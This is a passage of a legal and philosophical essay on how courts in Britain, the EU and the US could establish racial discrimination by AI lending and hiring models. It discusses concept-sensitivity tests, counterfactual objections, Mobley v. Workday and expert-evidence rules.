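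Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a definition that would help the lender. Someone discriminates directly, they argue, if they treat a person adversely and regard that person's protected attribute as a reason to do so. Nobody at the lender in Case A regarded race in this way, and it is doubtful whether a language model can regard anything as a reason. If it can, a race direction that lowers the score is about the best evidence one could expect that the model regarded race as one. But the definition would also seem to make *James* a case of indirect discrimination, since the council did not regard being male as a reason to charge anyone, so a lower court in Britain could not easily adopt it.

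Someone also has to be legally responsible. Kelly-Lyth argues that if an employer's paper form took five points off anyone who had attended a girls' school, the employer would be liable whatever the person adding up the scores was thinking, and that replacing the form with an algorithm should make no difference. This seems right, since the EU directives require that there be no discrimination, without specifying who must commit it. The British Act refers to "a person", which in law includes a company.

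Adding a human reviewer could complicate a British claim. In *CLFIS (UK) Ltd v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager who innocently relies on a colleague's biased report does not discriminate by doing so, and that the claimant should challenge the report. If a loan officer made the final decision in Case A, the applicant would be wise to challenge the model's score as well as the officer's denial.

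### Who has to prove it

The rules of proof may matter as much as the definition. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the burden of proof moves to the defendant once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination. It added that national law may allow the claimant to use statistics to establish those facts.

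The Court developed this approach for employers whose decisions nobody could follow. In 1989 it ruled on a Danish company, Danfoss, that added individual supplements to its workers' basic pay. *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, a summary by the Czech government office (Úřad vlády ČR), explains that men earned more than women on average in two pay grades, and that a woman could not find out why a man doing the same work was paid more. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less than men on average across a relatively large group of workers, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise, the workers would have had no effective protection.

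A language model that reads letters is at least as opaque as Danfoss's pay supplements. With 1,000 applicants of each race, the eight-point gap in Cases A and C is about four standard errors from zero, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Courts might not extend *Danfoss* from pay to lending. The lender would also reply that the women in *Danfoss* were in the same pay grades as the men, while its applicants may differ in income and debts. An applicant should therefore compare people with similar finances. If most of the gap remained, a court could well require the lender to explain it.

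Once the burden of proof has shifted, the lender has to show that race played no part, so the weaknesses of concept-sensitivity tests hurt the lender instead of the applicant. The lender's evidence would be the unchanged gap in Case C, and each way that removal can miss race would be a reason for the court to reject it. The lender could strengthen that evidence by showing that the test, using the same direction and layer, detects a known bias in an altered copy of the model.

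### What an applicant can find out

None of this gives an applicant access to the model. A German company twice rejected Meister, a Russian-born engineer, for a software job without interviewing her. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But it added that a complete refusal to disclose information could help support a presumption of discrimination. A lender that refused to let an independent expert test its model would take a similar risk, though the refusal alone would probably not be enough to establish the presumption.

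Data-protection law provides a more direct route to an explanation of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the credit agency gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data when a solely automated decision significantly affects them.

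The explanation must be understandable. The Court ruled that a company cannot satisfy this requirement with a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the process. An expert report full of gradients and concept directions would not satisfy it either. However, a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

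An applicant in Case A might therefore learn that the lender would have approved her with €5,000 less debt. That explanation could be true but omit that the lender would also have approved her if her letter had not mentioned her church. The ruling entitles her to know which of her personal data the model used, so the lender should tell her if the model used the mention of her church. But the lender may not know whether it did, and the judgment doesn't expressly require the lender to run a concept-sensitivity test to find out.

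Companies often refuse to explain their models, claiming that the models are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally excluded such information from disclosure. A court could use this procedure to examine a model's internals without making them public, although the case was about explaining one person's credit assessment and did not create a general right to audit. British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

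### The three lenders in Europe

The applicants in Case A, including those denied before the audit, have a much better claim than they would have in the United States. In Britain, they should probably rely on the comparison with unconscious bias, because an imperfect race direction fails the exact-correspondence test. In the EU, they could make both arguments. Neither argument is certain to succeed. *Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010* argues that British law can already deal with much digital discrimination by employers, but finds no case law directly on the subject.

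If a court rejected the claim of direct discrimination, the removal result could still support a claim of indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth argues that an employer should use a less biased system if one is reasonably available and equally accurate, and the same reasoning applies to a lender. The altered model in Case A almost eliminates the gap. If it predicted defaults as well as the original, the lender would struggle to show that it needed the original.

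In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice found direct discrimination when an employer said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. No rejected applicant had complained, but the statement would deter people from applying. The lack of an identifiable victim is therefore not an obstacle by itself in Case B, but as far as the auditor can tell, the lender has not deterred or disadvantaged anyone. The comparison with how someone "would be" treated refers to another person in a comparable situation, and no person's situation includes having an auditor amplify a direction inside the model. An applicant would need evidence that an ordinary letter with different racial cues got a different decision.

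In Case C, the applicants' best claim is for indirect discrimination, since they can show the gap without knowing its cause. The lender might justify using neighbourhoods by showing that they help predict what a house will be worth if the borrower defaults. The lender would find it harder to justify marking someone down for a school or a church, and would need to know whether its model does so.

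## Objections to counterfactuals about race and sex

The American but-for test and the European definition of direct discrimination both depend on how a lender would have treated an applicant of another race. Some statisticians think this question has no answer when it is about the same person. Some legal scholars and philosophers think an answer would not, by itself, establish discrimination. Concept-sensitivity tests largely avoid the statisticians' objection because they change a model rather than a person. The legal scholars and philosophers' objection still applies, because an auditor who builds a "race direction" has to decide what counts as race.

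### Changing race and nothing else

In the standard statistical framework, the effect of a treatment is the difference between two outcomes for the same person, one with the treatment and one without. If someone's headache lasts two hours without a pill and would last one hour with it, the pill's effect is one hour. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains why many statisticians who use this framework deny that race can be a cause. (The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a $50,000 bank loan without collateral or identification.) Their argument has four steps:

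1. An effect is a difference between two outcomes for the same person.
2. A cause must therefore be something that could either happen or not happen to that person at a given moment, without changing her past.
3. A person's race is not like this. She has lived with it since birth, and it has affected where she grew up, which schools she attended and how she speaks.
4. The "effect of her race" on a loan decision is therefore undefined.

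The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin summed up the underlying principle as "no causation without manipulation". The third step also creates a problem for studies of ordinary records. A researcher who compares Black and white applicants with the same education and income is controlling for things that race helped to produce, and may remove part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

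The objection is that nobody can change a person's race and nothing else, and that it is unclear what doing so would mean. By contrast, Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that everyone knows what an experiment that made people smoke would look like, even though no ethics board would allow it. One philosopher has imagined changing someone's race by altering the genes of a fetus. But a woman who had lived her whole life as a member of another race might never have applied for the job in question, so even this experiment would not show whether the employer discriminated against her.

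### Perceived race and the bundle of sticks

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the decision-maker instead of the applicant. The treatment is then the decision-maker's perception of the applicant's race, which a researcher can change without changing the applicant's race. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, for example, fictitious applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025).

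Under this proposal, researchers may control for facts settled before the decision-maker perceived the person's race, but not for anything that the perception could have influenced. A federal judge in North Carolina broke this rule in 2015, in a case about police treatment of Latino drivers. The government's expert had analysed 20,059 traffic stops, and the judge objected that the analysis did not account for things like drivers' attitudes towards the officer. But an officer who has noticed that a driver is Latino may speak to him differently and get a different response.

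The method's drawback is that it ignores everything that happened before the encounter. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that it requires "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". That seems reasonable for a lawsuit against one lender, which did not create segregated schools. Weinberger objects that the proposal depends too much on who perceived the applicant's race and when. The résumé experiment, for example, is informative even if nobody knows how many people at each company read the résumés.

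In 2016, Sen and Wasow suggested thinking of race as a "bundle of sticks". A researcher can't change the whole bundle but can change some of its parts, such as a person's name, neighbourhood or dialect. Many experiments do this, and an auditor could easily do the same with a model by finding a separate direction for each part.

The view that race is a bundle of parts, such as name, neighbourhood and dialect, has two weaknesses. First, Weinberger notes that it doesn't explain why the researchers replaced Greg with Jamal on résumés and not with some other name. They chose Jamal because employers take it as a sign of race, so the name is better described as a proxy for race than as a part of it. Second, Kohler-Hausmann objects that the parts may not have fixed effects of their own. What a neighbourhood or a dialect signals depends on the rest of the bundle, so changing one part may change the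 effects of the others.

### Race as a set of social relations

Kohler-Hausmann has a deeper objection, which would apply even if researchers could change perceived race perfectly. She starts from the view, widely held among social scientists, that history, not biology, produced racial categories. Slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law turned certain physical features into signs of social standing. On this view, skin colour and names are signs of race, and race is the system of relations and meanings behind them.

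She illustrates this with an imaginary island where people called Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who concluded that capes cause people to step aside would misunderstand the custom, because people step aside for Royals, and a cape matters only because of what it means on the island.

If race works like this, the signs of race also change what other facts mean. Suppose a researcher lists a high-school diploma for both a Black and a white job applicant to give them the same education. In a segregated city, an employer may assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school. The researcher could name the same mostly white school on both résumés, but then the Black applicant would be an unusual graduate of that school and the white applicant a typical one. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no two applicants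 can be identical except for race, unless "race" means something as superficial as freckles. If race were that superficial, there would be no special reason to have laws against racial discrimination.

She therefore treats discrimination as what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and judges, as "cowardly" does. Calling a decision discriminatory says that it relied on, or reinforced, the social meaning of race in a morally objectionable way. Establishing this requires knowledge of the society and a view about what its members owe one another, as well as a difference in outcomes.

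The lawsuit over Harvard's admissions shows that people can agree on how much race affected a decision but disagree about whether the decision was fair. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 95% chance if Harvard had treated him as an African-American applicant. Someone could accept this figure and still deny that Harvard had wronged him, because they think universities should take account of racial disadvantage. The Supreme Court disagreed with this view of what is fair, rather than with the calculation.

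Kohler-Hausmann thinks experiments with names can provide evidence of discrimination, but attributes their persuasiveness to a widely shared moral belief that people with the same credentials should get the same response. Where people don't share such a belief, the same design proves much less. If a man and a woman apply for an office job in identical skirts and only the woman gets an offer, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks employers may expect men and women to wear.

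### Sex in causal models, and what people perceive

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann turned this into an objection to methods that use causal diagrams to make algorithms fair. These diagrams show sex or race as one variable, with arrows to others. In Mossé and colleagues' reconstruction, such a diagram works only if one can change each variable without automatically changing the others, a condition called modularity. A diagram with separate variables for "red" and "crimson" fails because nothing can stop being red and stay crimson. Sex has a similar relationship to some of the other variables if norms about clothing or work are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society, and not merely effects of being one.

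Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply the same reasoning to Greiner and Rubin's proposal. They imagine a prosecutor reading the files of two people, one Black and one white, arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A researcher would say the files match on location, but the prosecutor may expect to find a Black person in Brownsville and be surprised to find a white one there. Two files with the same location can therefore differ in how much that location surprises the prosecutor.

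They cite psychological evidence that people do perceive race in this way. In one line of research, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. Other studies found that distinctively Black names led people to make assumptions about class and criminal records.

If an employer's idea of a Black applicant includes assumptions about class, then researchers who hold class fixed remove part of the effect of perceived race that they say they are measuring. They may have a good reason to remove it, perhaps because employers are entitled to consider some facts related to class, but that reason is moral rather than statistical.

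Moral assumptions can even determine who counts as the victim. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention a study in which prosecutors charged white people arrested for minor offences more often than Black people with the same arrest charges and number of previous arrests. On the usual view, this is discrimination against white people. But if the police arrest Black people more readily, a previous arrest is weaker evidence of a Black person's conduct, and a prosecutor who allows for this might be treating both groups fairly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still think tests of discrimination are possible, but they want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

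### Two defences of causal tests

Weinberger accepts that race may be a social construct but denies that this rules out causal tests. In the résumé experiment, researchers changed the applicant's name, which signals race. They replaced a name that a Black applicant might have with one that the same applicant might plausibly have had if white, and observed how employers responded. The applicant's race stayed the same, but the result shows how race affects hiring through that signal.

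In the case of art forgery, a researcher cannot turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see how much less people bid. This test works even though the value of authenticity is as much a social creation as the standing of the island's Royals. Similarly, dressing a commoner in a cape would show whether islanders treat Royals differently, but not why they do or whether it is wrong.

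The method works best when there are only a few signals and a researcher can change each separately. Weinberger describes a staged version of a 2016 presidential debate in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, each copying the original's words and gestures. Many audience members liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't establish that Clinton's sex had not hurt her, because a man's smile may not mean the same as a woman's, and perhaps the actor should have smiled less. If every word and gesture is a signal of gender, changing the signals means changing everything, and Weinberger agrees that a causal test no longer makes sense in that case. The method also cannot separate race from class, because choosing the signals already requires assuming how the two differ.

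Mossé and colleagues think this defence concedes too much. If names, universities and social position are all only signals of race, then race itself is little more than appearance and ancestry. They propose using two causal models at different levels of detail. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. It pecked because the object was red, and it also pecked because the object was crimson. "Red" summarises crimson, scarlet and other shades, and it is a good summary because changing any of them to any shade of blue has the same effect on the bird.

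On this account, race summarises features such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. Changing someone's race means changing some of those features, just as changing an object's colour means changing its shade. The modularity problem disappears because race and its components are in separate models, linked by a statement that specifies which components make up which race.

The summary is useful only to the extent that the features it covers have consistent effects. Suppose that replacing Greg with Jamal on a résumé lowers the chance of an interview by ten percentage points, while replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by two. Race then has no single effect on interviews, and a researcher who reports an average has to justify the weights. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any definition of race would be consistent enough across settings.

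Defenders of these counterfactuals agree with their opponents that choosing a comparison requires moral judgement. Even the "change one thing at a time" rule in *Bostock* was open to two readings, since the majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women. A researcher may also hold fixed something that is part of the category. Comparing men and women who all wear skirts makes sense if the aim is to find out whether employers penalise men for unconventional dress. This defence seems to me the most successful because it keeps the causal question and makes the moral choices visible, though it leaves those choices to be defended separately.

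### When the decision-maker is a model

The manipulation objection has very little force against steering or removal, because the auditor compares two runs of the same model on the same letter and doesn't have to change anyone's past. The auditor can also observe both outcomes, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient with and without a pill at the same time. The difference between the two runs is a well-defined causal effect, but that doesn't establish that it is an effect of race.

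An auditor can do better than Greiner and Rubin in one respect. Sen and Wasow point out that a researcher can control the name on a résumé but not what an employer perceives on reading it. An auditor, by contrast, can change the model's internal representation directly. The test then shows what the model would have done if it had represented this applicant as white. It doesn't show what would have happened if she had been white all her life, but courts can hardly have that question in mind when they apply a but-for test to a loan.

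Weinberger's account also gives a reason to distrust very strong steering, because the researcher must set the signal to a value it would have if the person belonged to the other group. Shifting a letter by the average difference between Black and white applicants' letters roughly meets this condition, but the forty-fold shift in the experiment behind Case B does not.

The argument about perception is a more serious objection. Suppose a letter mentions two years out of work. A model's early layers might treat this as a sign of family duties if the rest of the letter seems to come from a white applicant, and as a sign of unreliability if it seems to come from a Black one. An auditor who removes the race direction at a later layer would leave the judgement of unreliability in place and so underestimate the effect of race. Fuentes and Mueller's finding that names alone moved candidates along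 an expertise direction suggests that something like this can happen.

It may be impossible to separate a human prosecutor's perception of race from their interpretation of everything else. In a model, an auditor can at least look for a separation by removing race at one layer after another and checking when the removal stops changing the model's representation of unreliability. If removing race before a certain layer makes the model represent the two applicants as equally reliable, and removing it after that layer does not, the model formed its racial interpretation at about that point. An auditor who knows which interpretations to look for can therefore measure the entanglement that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe.

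Auditors can also test for the consistency that Mossé and colleagues require by changing the church, the school and the neighbourhood in a letter one at a time, choosing changes that shift readers' guesses about the applicant's race by the same amount. If all three changes lower the approval score about equally, the model can reasonably be called sensitive to race. If only the neighbourhood change lowers the score, it would be misleading to call the model sensitive to race, because it is responding to the neighbourhood.

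### Choosing which cues belong to race

Before running any of these tests, the auditor has to decide which cues to count. In Case A, removing the race direction raised the approval rate for Black applicants from 22% to 28%, or by 60 people in every 1,000. Suppose that the direction combined three kinds of cue: neighbourhood, dialect, and the churches and schools that applicants mention. Suppose also that neutralising the neighbourhood cues alone would add 30 approvals, dialect 20, and churches and schools 10, and that these effects simply add up. (In a real model they might not.)

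| Cues that the auditor counts as race | Black applicants approved after removal | Extra approvals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood, dialect, churches and schools | 28% | 60 |
| Dialect, churches and schools | 25% | 30 |
| Neighbourhood, churches and schools | 26% | 40 |
| Churches and schools only | 23% | 10 |

Every row uses the same model and letters, and none of the four auditors made a mistake. Yet their estimates of how many loans Black applicants lost because of the model's sensitivity to race range from 10 to 60, so a court's finding would depend on which auditor it relied on.

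An auditor who changes an applicant's race in a counterfactual might leave the neighbourhood the same, because a mortgage lender needs to know what a house is worth. Another might change it too, because segregation is a large part of what race means in American cities and lenders once refused loans to whole Black neighbourhoods. Dialect probably does little to predict whether someone will repay a loan, which is a reason to change it along with race. But some Black applicants don't use the dialect and some other applicants do, so a lender could argue that a penalty for dialect is not a penalty for race.

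The right choice may also depend on the type of loan. If the lender used the same model for car loans, house prices would no longer justify excluding neighbourhood. The measured effect could then rise from 30 to 60 without any change to the model.

The auditor could compromise by counting only the part of the neighbourhood effect that house prices don't explain. If 20 of the 30 extra approvals remain when the auditor compares neighbourhoods with similar prices, the total is 50. But the auditor has to choose which prices to use, and in a segregated city prices may reflect race.

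Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) describes the same difficulty with job applicants. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, and a researcher wants to know how an employer would treat his white counterpart, Greg. Greg might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there to allow for the school's gap between Black and white students, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby to allow for the national gap. Both gaps could be accurate, so the facts can't determine which Greg is the right one. An auditor who moves a letter's neighbourhood cues to a "white" average must similarly choose among the averages for the lender's white applicants, for the whole city, and for white people with the applicant's income.

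The choice of cues could even turn Case C into Case A. Removing the race direction in Case C changed nothing, but the model may still give people lower scores because of their neighbourhoods. If the auditor left neighbourhood out of the direction, another auditor who included it might find that removing the direction closed much of the gap. Kohler-Hausmann argues more generally that the law can't separate disparate treatment from disparate impact by saying that race causes the first and something merely correlated with race causes the second, because the correlated things are often part of what race is.

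American courts are unlikely to accept that soon, and the distinction may have other grounds, such as the lender's intent. But her point matters in practice while federal regulators pursue only disparate treatment in lending. A lender that persuades a judge to treat neighbourhood as separate from race may remove half the evidence against it without changing its model.

### How courts use but-for tests anyway

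Courts have shown little interest in these doubts. *Bostock* and *Comcast* both rely on but-for causation, and lower courts have long reasoned similarly. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, quoted in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical worker of another race the same way. This test does not specify which facts about the worker must stay fixed.

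In practice, judges decide this by asking whether people were "similarly situated", and their answer often determines who wins. Kohler-Hausmann, who was an expert in one such case, describes a group of New York prosecutions in which the government used informants to draw people into planning fake robberies. None of the 95 defendants was white. The judge still refused to order the government to disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants had not identified a white person with a similar record who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and whom the government had then left alone.

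In a related case in Chicago, the defendants' expert claimed to have isolated the effect of race, and the government's expert disputed this. The court rejected the discrimination claim, partly because it did not think the defendants had found a comparable group of white people. Much of this apparently statistical dispute was about which differences between Black and white defendants should count as legitimate reasons for treating them differently. The lender in Case A could similarly insist that only applicants from the same neighbourhood are similarly situated.

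Courts still have a good reason to ask causal questions. An employer can usually turn someone down out of personal dislike without breaking discrimination law. Weinberger argues that without some way of asking whether race made a difference, nobody could distinguish such a rejection from racial discrimination, and that this would be "crippling" for legal protection. Kohler-Hausmann's alternative would also need evidence about what a lender's model responds to, even if that evidence could not settle the case.

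### How much the evidence loses

The critiques are strongest against the claim that a test is value-free. An expert can use a test to show that the model would have approved 60 more Black applicants if certain cues had been neutral, but not that those cues constitute race or that the lender had no right to consider them. An expert who testifies that "the effect of race was 60 loans" has combined a measurement with a definition of race and a view about fair lending.

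This objection weakens a positive result more when the definition is more controversial. If a model rejects applicants when their names change from Greg to Jamal, the objection hardly matters, because almost nobody thinks a lender should consider names. In Case A, the lender might win the argument about neighbourhood and still have to explain 30 lost loans. If it also won the argument about dialect, it would have to explain only 10, few enough that the auditor would need to rule out chance and general damage to the model.

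These objections weaken negative results more than positive ones. Mossé and colleagues point out that showing race has no effect would require testing every comparison that matters morally, whereas one good comparison can be enough to show that it has an effect. The lender in Case C has tested one direction, built from one selection of cues. Even if the lender removed that direction perfectly, finding no change in decisions would show only that those cues made no difference.

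Free-text letters make this harder, because almost any phrase might suggest an applicant's race to some reader. They are more like the staged debate than a résumé with only the name changed.

An auditor can deal with much of this by listing the cues before the test, giving a reason for including or excluding each one, and reporting the result for every reasonable combination. The lender's expert would probably still rely on a different combination from the applicant's expert. But the judge could then see that the experts agree about how the model behaves and disagree about whether a mortgage lender may count an applicant's neighbourhood against her.

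## What courts have accepted as evidence about algorithms

Published rulings and press reports on the leading American cases about algorithms don't mention any test of a model's internal representations. The plaintiffs' expert in *Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent case, might have run one, but this seems unlikely because Workday says the expert gave no opinion on causation. Plaintiffs have mostly relied on rejections, surveys, lists of a system's inputs, and companies' descriptions of their own products. They have mostly sued for disparate impact, which requires them to show a system's effect on a group but not how the system produces it. An expert who offered a concept-sensitivity test would therefore be asking a judge to accept a new kind of evidence.

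### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and getting none. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections arrived within hours, which the plaintiffs say suggests that no person reviewed the applications. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race to the software.

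In 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She held that Workday could be liable even though it was not the employer, because employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. The plaintiff, Mobley, knew very little about how the software worked, but he didn't need to at that stage, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they support a plausible claim.

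In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join an age discrimination claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists what the plaintiffs must prove: a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. Suppose the software recommends 10% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones because it favours recently fashionable programming languages. The software has caused the disparity whether or not it represents age internally. The plaintiffs would therefore not need a concept-sensitivity test to establish the causal link, though Workday could still argue that the preference was reasonable.

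Such a test would be more relevant to another allegation, that a tool called Workday Assessment Connector can learn that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. The tool could do this only if something in its data or internal activity distinguished those candidates from others. An expert could look for that information, remove it, and check whether the recommendations changed. But Workday told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features. If that is correct, the expert would have to test those companies' models.

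Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin refused in June 2026 to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' newer claims. She held that California's discrimination laws could cover applicants outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

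Activation patching might show whether an employment gap lowers someone's score because the model infers illness or because it counts fewer years of experience. The plaintiffs may not need to know which, because the Americans with Disabilities Act also forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the employer can justify them.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI features ever scored most of these people. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that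 had not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join such a case have usually had many rejections. Suppose that older applicants get interviews 4% of the time when the features are off and 2% when they are on. Someone who sends 20 applications to employers with the features off and 20 to employers with them on would expect 0.8 interviews from the first group and 0.4 from the second, so most such people would report mostly rejections from both. Detecting the difference would require interview rates for all applicants, including those who did well.

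Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. The expert could run an internal test without applicants' ages by building an age direction from outside examples, such as résumés that differ only in their graduation dates, and checking whether removing it changes the scores of real applicants. This wouldn't show how many people over 40 were disadvantaged. The expert would also have to repeat the test for each of the three challenged features, which two companies built from different data and which each employer configures for itself. Lin will hear both of Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027.

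### Housing, insurance and advertising

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, which began in Massachusetts in 2022, two Black women with government housing vouchers challenged a score that landlords used to screen tenants. They objected that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for vouchers paying much of the rent. They combined this objection with statistics on credit and race to argue disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. A judge let the central claims proceed in 2023. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to restrict its use of scores for voucher holders.

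In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners say the insurer's fraud-detection software subjects their claims to extra scrutiny and delay. They cited a survey of about 800 homeowners, in which Black policyholders reported more paperwork and slower payment. They also alleged that the software used data that could act as proxies for race. In 2023, a judge dismissed part of the case but allowed a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

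In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, a mother wanted her disabled son to move into her apartment, but CoreLogic's screening product reported a disqualifying criminal record, an old shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction. The plaintiffs alleged discrimination by race and disability, and supported the race claim with statistics on contact with the criminal justice system. After a trial, the judge ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims in 2023, largely because landlords chose the criteria and decided whom to accept. She also found that the company had broken credit-reporting law in handling the mother's request for her son's file. Both sides appealed.

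In *United States v. Meta*, the Justice Department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact in housing advertising. In the 2022 settlement, it accepted as a remedy Meta's agreement to build a system that compares the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with the people who actually see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 42% of the actual audience, the difference is eight percentage points. Targets set later required Meta to keep the difference to ten points or less for 91.7% of covered advertisements when measured by sex and 81% when measured by estimated race. Meta could therefore comply without showing whether its models represented race, as long as the audiences were similar enough.

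Banks and colleagues list *Does 1 Through 26 v. Meta Platforms*, filed in California on 13 July 2026, among high-profile workplace lawsuits over employers' use of AI. The case could become important, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations and doesn't show what evidence a judge will accept.

| Case | Main evidence of discrimination | What an internal test might add |
|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Repeated rejections, their timing, and Workday's product descriptions | Whether scores respond to cues to race, age or disability |
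| *Louis v. SafeRent* | The score's inputs and statistics on credit | Little, because the plaintiffs objected to the effects of known inputs |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* | A survey and the alleged use of proxies | Whether cues to race raise the fraud score |
| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* | Criminal-justice statistics, documents and testimony | Nothing, because the product applied landlords' settings to criminal records |
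| *United States v. Meta* | The design of the system and the audiences it reached | Whether advertisement delivery depended on a learned summary of race |

Courts already have ways to assess some kinds of output evidence, such as paired testing, in which a Black person and a white person with similar qualifications ask the same landlord about an apartment. The Supreme Court held in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) that a Black tester who received false information could sue. A name swap applies the same idea to a model, so a judge should find it fairly familiar.

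Experts also use regressions to estimate whether a racial gap remains after accounting for factors such as experience. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court said that leaving out a variable will normally make a regression less persuasive rather than inadmissible. An expert whose race direction might also capture poverty could cite *Bazemore*, but the comparison is imperfect because the expert has to establish that the direction represents race at all, while everyone agrees on what the race column in a payroll file records.

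### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side calling an expert must show it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. The committee that drafts the rules added the words "more likely than not" in 2023 because some judges had been treating serious weaknesses in an expert's methods as a matter for the jury. An expert therefore can't leave disputes over the choice of layer or example texts to cross-examination.

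In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges several factors to consider when deciding whether to admit scientific testimony: whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this approach to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

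Concept-sensitivity tests do well on testability. If an expert claims that a direction in a model stands for race and affects its decisions, another expert with access to the model can check the claim using random directions, a direction for poverty, and a copy of the model with a known bias. It is harder to confirm that the direction stands only for race, but a single good counterexample can refute that claim.

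The methods also have a substantial published literature. TCAV appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2018, and LEACE at another in 2023. Both sides can use this literature, because some of it shows that an auditor can change the result by choosing different examples. An expert who cites the original TCAV paper should expect the other side to cite "Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification."

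The error rate is a much bigger problem, because nobody has established one for race audits of lending models. An expert could estimate one for a particular procedure by testing it on 200 copies of a model made to ignore race as far as possible and 200 made to use it. If the test wrongly flagged 10 of the first group and missed 30 of the second, its false-alarm rate would be 5% and its miss rate 15%. Making the copies may be affordable, since Tripathy and Buckmann trained a strong bias into Gemma-3 for less than a dollar. But a deliberately planted bias may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

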